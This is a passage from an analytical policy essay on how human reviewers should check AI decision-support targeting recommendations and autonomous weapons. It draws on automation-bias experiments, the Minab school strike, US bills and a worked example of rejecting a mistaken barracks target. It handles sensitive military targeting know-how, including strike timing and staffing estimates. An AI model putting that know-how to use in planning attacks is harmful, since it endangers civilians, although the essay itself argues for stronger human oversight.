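People deferred most in the drone experiment, where they had no evidence left to look at. They deferred less when they could compare an aircraft with a guide, and the Australian labels had no measurable effect on people watching the scene themselves. Being able to check the evidence is a plausible reason for these differences, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. A reviewer who has only a target folder is in much the same position as the participants in the drone experiment.

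According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software may therefore lower the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, but it can still reduce the number of wrong targets approved. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers could miss all of them and still approve fewer wrong targets than the 20 in the first example. The danger is that commanders would keep counting human review as a safeguard after it had stopped catching errors.

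**Time pressure and workload.** In the aircraft experiment, participants changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Horowitz and Kahn varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this figure doesn't show the effect of time alone. The drone, aircraft and Australian experiments also provide little evidence about workload, because each person made only 10 or 12 decisions. Staff handling hundreds of targets a day may well become less careful.

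**Experience with AI.** Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their model predicts that people with the least AI background would do so 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make staff more willing to follow the software without helping them spot its errors, though the researchers did not test any training.

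**Displayed confidence.** The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the first kind, although the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to rely more on a tested system. But a reassuring label could also mislead reviewers if the system was tested in conditions unlike those of the war.

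When participants in the Israeli study were given more detailed information, they became equally willing to approve strikes based on software and strikes based on human officers. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations". Whether reviewers would then catch more wrong recommendations depends on what the explanation contains. At Minab, more detail from the old record would only have made the site's identification as a naval base more convincing.

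Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found designs work best when they push people to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's keeps the software from influencing that first answer, but they may still change their minds. Participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments answered first, and many switched after seeing the advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much answering first helped. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment in which measures to encourage analytical thinking reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals,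 not identifying targets.

### From volunteers to targeting staff

Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for military operators because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. But the cadets did much better in practice and followed wrong advice less often, which undermines that argument. Studies of civilian volunteers may therefore underestimate trained staff, at least when the evidence is visible. Holbrook and colleagues do not claim that their task resembles real military procedures, and they call for tests with military personnel.

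Other features of the experiments could make reviewers look better than they would be at work. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than if one recommendation in 20 had been wrong. They also knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and no commander was waiting for more targets. The officer who described 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets worked under very different conditions. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong.

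Cadets and trainee officers are not experienced analysts either. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. They also point out that an army's procedures can require staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. Reviewers who follow such procedures may approve wrong targets even if they have no automation bias, and an experiment on individual judgement would not detect this.

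The aircraft experiments tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they overlook a problem because the software raises no alert. Skitka and her colleagues found both errors in 1999. Some of the staff preparing targets before the Minab strike may have made the second error, since they reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence.

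## What should human review involve?

A hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 covered human review of a decision-support system's recommendations, among other topics. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, a former Air Force officer who now researches applied ethics. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Critics at the hearing also said targeting may become too fast for people to authenticate.

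Reviewers whose only job is to approve targets need a better-defined role. Giving reviewers more than 20 seconds per target requires more reviewers or fewer targets.

Several bills in the US Congress deal with military AI, and nearly all require some form of human control. But Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that the Senate's proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

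### The reviewer's tasks

For a planned strike recommended by a decision-support system, a useful review would include at least these tasks:

1. Read each factual premise separately, with its source and the date someone last observed it to be true.
2. Obtain a new observation that could reveal a change.
3. Look for evidence that the target is something else.
4. Consult someone outside the targeting team.
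5. Write down the decision and the reasons for it.
6. Refuse if a premise is still in doubt, without being penalised for it.
7. Make sure someone watches the target until impact and can cancel the attack.

Three House members introduced a bill in July 2026 that would make part of this compulsory. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a good idea, but MIDB, the old American target database, is a non-AI source. Staff could have checked Maven's recommendation of the Minab site against it, found a match, and arguably complied. The rule would be stronger if it required an observation newer than the target record and independent of it.

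The third task matters because several sources can agree and still be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

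Ramos thinks software that combines sensor feeds and flags contradictions might have changed the outcome. A reviewer can do something similar by asking what else could explain the evidence. The snipers and machine-gunners could confirm that people were moving, but this was weak evidence of who they were. For a suspected barracks, the reviewer should ask what signs there would be if the building housed a school or clinic, and then look for them.

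The outside reviewer should have information that is not in the target folder and should not work for the officer who needs more targets. American civilian-harm teams were able to do this job before the Pentagon cut them. An aid organisation's list of clinics would also help, but staff need to have a copy already, because checking a site with the organisation would reveal the planned target.

When reviewers write down their reasons, others can check their work. One Senate bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions, but Just Security notes that the proposals offer little guidance on what those records should contain. At a minimum, the records should show which images and reports the reviewer opened, how old that material was, and how long the review took. An army could also test its reviewers by planting a few errors in the target records used in training exercises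 and counting how many they catch.

The right to refuse may be the hardest part to put into practice. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require training in how to question, override or disengage military AI. Training would help, but a reviewer may still approve a doubtful target if the commander is impatient for a full list. So a refusal should stop the target from advancing until a more senior officer has examined the doubt and given written reasons for overruling it. Nobody should assess reviewers by how many targets they approve.

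These rules would be harder to change if they were set in law rather than in Pentagon directives. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), warns that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise directives without Congress's approval. But Congress shouldn't write a detailed checklist into the law, since the useful checks will change with the software. It could require a recent independent observation, a written record and the right to refuse, and leave the rest to the military.

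### Reviewing an invented target record

Suppose a decision-support system recommends a two-storey building at the edge of town as a target and labels it "barracks, 97%". The reviewer sets the score aside and goes through the factual claims behind the recommendation.

| Premise | Evidence in the file | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | A satellite image from two nights ago | The building is standing | Pass |
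| It is at this location | Coordinates measured on the same image | They agree with a separate survey | Pass |
| It has this identity | Outline, address and description | The reports are about this building, not the one next door | Pass |
| It has this function now | A remark dated 2026 and a city map | Both rely on one photograph from 2019 | Stop |
| These civilians are near | "No concerns submitted" | Nobody has made a recent assessment | Unresolved |
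| Nothing changes before impact | An assumption | Nobody has the job of watching | Unresolved |

The reviewer asks when anyone last saw evidence that soldiers used the building. The answer is 2019, seven years ago, so the attack does not go ahead. The new image doesn't help because it was taken at night and shows nobody.

The reviewer asks for a daytime image, which shows a wall between the building and the old parade ground, and a new gate onto the street. Older images show that the wall went up in 2022, so the change had been visible for years, as it had been at Minab.

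A new wall and street gate are evidence that the soldiers have left, but not proof, because armies also build walls. Suppose these changes are four times as likely if the soldiers have left as if they are still there. A reviewer who began with a 90% probability that the building was a barracks, or odds of 9 to 1, would lower the odds to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%.

The reviewer then asks an analyst outside the targeting team to check, and the analyst finds a clinic listed at that address on the health ministry's website. If such a listing is nine times as likely when the building is a clinic, the odds fall to 0.25 to 1 and the probability to 20%. The reviewer rejects the target. Staff correct the record, add the clinic to the no-strike list and search for other targets that rely on the 2019 photograph.

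If the daytime image had instead shown soldiers lining up beside military lorries, the function premise would pass, and the reviewer would move on to the civilians. If the commander then approved the attack, the approval should expire after a set time, and someone would then have to look again.

One person should watch the building until impact, with a live view and a direct line to whoever can stop the weapon. That person also needs to know the last moment the strike can be cancelled. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes about 55 minutes to travel 800 kilometres, so families could arrive by bus after the launch. The building would still be a barracks, but the estimate of civilian harm used to approve the strike would be wrong. If the missile can't receive a message, the last useful look is before launch, and planners should count the flight time as part of the risk.

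An attack on a target that poses no immediate threat should also stop if the live view is lost and stopping is still possible. Otherwise, a cloud or a broken video link could remove the check without anyone deciding to skip it.

### Reviewing an autonomous weapon before launch

With an autonomous weapon, the reviewer has no individual target to check before launch and can only judge whether the weapon's matches are likely to be correct everywhere it might search. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended limits on the types of target, area, duration and situations of use, and the reviewer can check the planned attack against each one.

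| Limit | What to establish before launch | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Which civilian or friendly objects could match the target profile | The profile also fits common civilian objects |
| Area | What is inside it, and when someone last looked | Nobody has surveyed it recently |
| Duration | How long the information about the area will stay true | The weapon would search for longer than that |
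| Conditions | The light, weather and jamming in which testers measured its errors | The forecast is outside the tested range |

A simple formula shows why area and duration matter. Suppose *r* civilian lorries enter the search area each hour, the weapon mistakes a share *q* of them for launchers, and it searches for *t* hours. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−*rqt*)

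With two lorries an hour and a 1% error rate, the chance is about 1% for a half-hour search and 6% for a three-hour search. If the area is four times as large, so that eight lorries enter each hour, and the search lasts 12 hours, the chance rises to 62%. The weapon's software is the same in all three cases. To use the formula, the reviewer needs a count of the traffic, since nobody can estimate *r* without one.

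The software's mistakes may not be independent. If it misidentifies a local type of lorry nearly every time, even half an hour may be too long.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that autonomy has military value. But it warns against extending autonomous targeting from tightly limited air defence to ground fighting and cities, because trained software behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Ramos similarly thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. The distinction is useful, but he is too optimistic about using these weapons in the air, since the airliner that the Vincennes shot down was flying in a civilian air corridor.

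Pre-launch review can't account for changes that occur after the weapon loses contact, unless the weapon's sensors can detect them and its software responds correctly. For example, a ceasefire may begin, or headquarters may discover an error in the library of radar signals.

Reviewers therefore have to decide in advance what the weapon should do if it loses contact. If the plan depends on a supervisor, the weapon should break off the attack when the link fails. If commanders intend it to continue alone, they should review it as though nobody could intervene after launch. They would then need a smaller area and a shorter search.

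Even a short loss of control can be dangerous. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes a US Navy test in which a drone capsized a tugboat after being out of human control for only three minutes. The case is weak evidence about target recognition because the drone wasn't attacking anything, but a supervisor would have had to regain control within three minutes to prevent the accident.

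### The number of reviewers

If two people had each spent 30 minutes per target reviewing the 1,000 targets from the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the work would have taken 1,000 person-hours. That is about 42 people working for 24 hours without a break, or 125 people each working one eight-hour shift.

Review would take less staff time per day after the first day. Airwars, cited by Just Security, counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets over 40 days, an average of 425 a day. If each target took one person-hour to review, the two forces together would have needed about 53 reviewers a day working eight-hour shifts.

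Some systems produce far more candidates. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* says that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Reviewing each for an hour would take 300 people working 40 hours a week. Ukraine won't attack every asset it identifies, and a tank at the front needs less checking than a building in a town, but a long review of every detection is clearly impractical.

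Hehir also reports an American goal of 1,000 strikes in one hour. If the targets had to be reviewed as fast as they were attacked, 1,000 reviewers would have to be working at any moment. In practice, staff could review fixed targets over the preceding weeks and leave only a final check for the day of the attack. An army that can neither provide that many reviewers nor review targets in advance should attack fewer targets.

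Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If it took 250 people to fill 125 posts every day, allowing for days off, and each cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $62.5 million a year. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon requested $55 billion for 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems. The reviewers would cost little more than 0.1% of that. It would be harder to find and train 250 people who know the region, and to get enough recent satellite images when other parts of the force also want the satellites.

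### Sorting the targets

Reviewers don't have to spend the same time on every target. A warship photographed at sea that morning needs less checking than a building in a town that nobody has looked at since 2019. One possible division of 1,000 targets is:

| Group | Targets | Person-time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently observed, military by nature, far from civilians | 600 | 10 minutes | 100 hours |
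| Some doubt about age, function or surroundings | 300 | 1 hour | 300 hours |
| Old record, changeable function or many people nearby | 100 | 4 hours | 400 hours |

This takes 800 person-hours instead of 1,000, and the riskiest targets get four times as much attention. The numbers are invented, and in a war fought mainly in cities the third group could be much larger.

Sorting is risky because it relies on the records that the review is supposed to check. If staff had sorted by recorded function, the Minab school might have gone into the quickest group as a Guard naval facility, whereas sorting by the date of the last observation would have put it in the slowest. Staff should also measure the distance to homes on a recent image, and put any target with a missing date in the slowest group.

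They could then fully review a random sample of the quick group. Reviewing 60 of the 600 for an hour each instead of ten minutes would add 50 person-hours. If all 60 were correct, the army could be fairly confident that fewer than 30 of the 600 were wrong. That still leaves room for many mistakes, so a clean sample wouldn't justify dropping the ten-minute check.

The Senate's defence bill also uses two levels of risk, but it assigns them to systems instead of individual targets. This would miss most of the variation in risk, since the same software can recommend both a warship and a building that has become a school as targets.

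### The dispute over speed

Military officials have good reasons to value speed. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that AI had reduced the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East. In a video described by Lyngaas, he said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Ending that work is a gain, but it doesn't require a shorter review, and staff could use the time saved for checking.

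Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worries that it won't. He told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's current approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

How much delay is justified depends partly on whether the target will still be there. The formula used earlier, with its probability *p*, benefit *B* and cost *C*, can include this. Let *d* be the chance that the target escapes during the check. If the check is perfect, waiting is better on average when

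*d* < (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pB*)

With *p* at 96% and *C* at 20 times *B*, waiting is better unless the chance of escape is above 83%. With *p* at 99%, the limit is 20%. So a commander with good evidence about a mobile launcher may have reason to fire quickly, while one with an old record of a building has almost no reason to, because a building can't escape. Real checks miss some errors, which lowers these limits. The formula also leaves out what the launcher might do while the army waits, which could matter more than its escape.

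Missile defence is the clearest exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that the rules on autonomous weapons need updating. According to The Cipher Brief, one of his examples was a space-based interceptor that would hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. That would leave no time for a half-hour review of the target, but people can set the limits beforehand. The House bill would exempt missile defence, and the need for speed there doesn't justify hurrying an attack on a building.

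Another argument is that opponents won't wait. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). When two drone units fight each other, a side that stops to check every detection may lose, and its soldiers may die. This is a serious reason to agree on target types and areas before the fighting starts. But an opponent's speed doesn't make an old target record more accurate, and the missiles that hit the Minab school didn't help the United States stay ahead of Iran's navy.

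Claims about what opponents are doing also need checking. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a report of fully autonomous attacks in Ukraine, which Ukraine disputes, and notes that states may adapt to such claims before anyone has confirmed them. Armies could then abandon human checks to match an enemy that still uses them.

The best argument for less human review is that machines may make fewer mistakes. They don't get tired, whereas Ramos's platoon had been fighting for 20 hours when he gave the order to fire. If software is better than people at recognising tanks, an army should use it for that. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin reflects this argument. It would let the defence secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators.

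The comparison is fair only if both do the same job under the same conditions. A test with only correct target records would measure recognition but miss the kind of error that led to the Minab strike. A lower error rate can also still mean more mistaken attacks if the number of attacks rises. Just Security reports that the first day's target count in Iran was ten times what staff could process before they had Maven.

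The comparison can also include a person and a machine working together. Ramos wants software to inform the decision and a person to make it. That makes sense when the person has access to information the software doesn't, such as a clinic's website that nobody connected to the targeting system.

Human Rights Watch thinks review is not enough for now. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have agreed on rules and safeguards. This would probably slow the production of targets and give staff more time for each one, but it wouldn't correct the old records. An army that rejects the moratorium should at least be able to show that its reviewers have the time and evidence to do the tasks listed above.

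Hehir raises the problem that even a good review of each target could allow too many civilian deaths in total. A commander might lawfully accept ten civilian deaths in one strike, but 1,000 such strikes in a day could kill 10,000 civilians. A reviewer who sees one target at a time has no reason to notice the total. Someone would have to keep a running count of expected civilian deaths and have the authority to pause the campaign when it rises too high.
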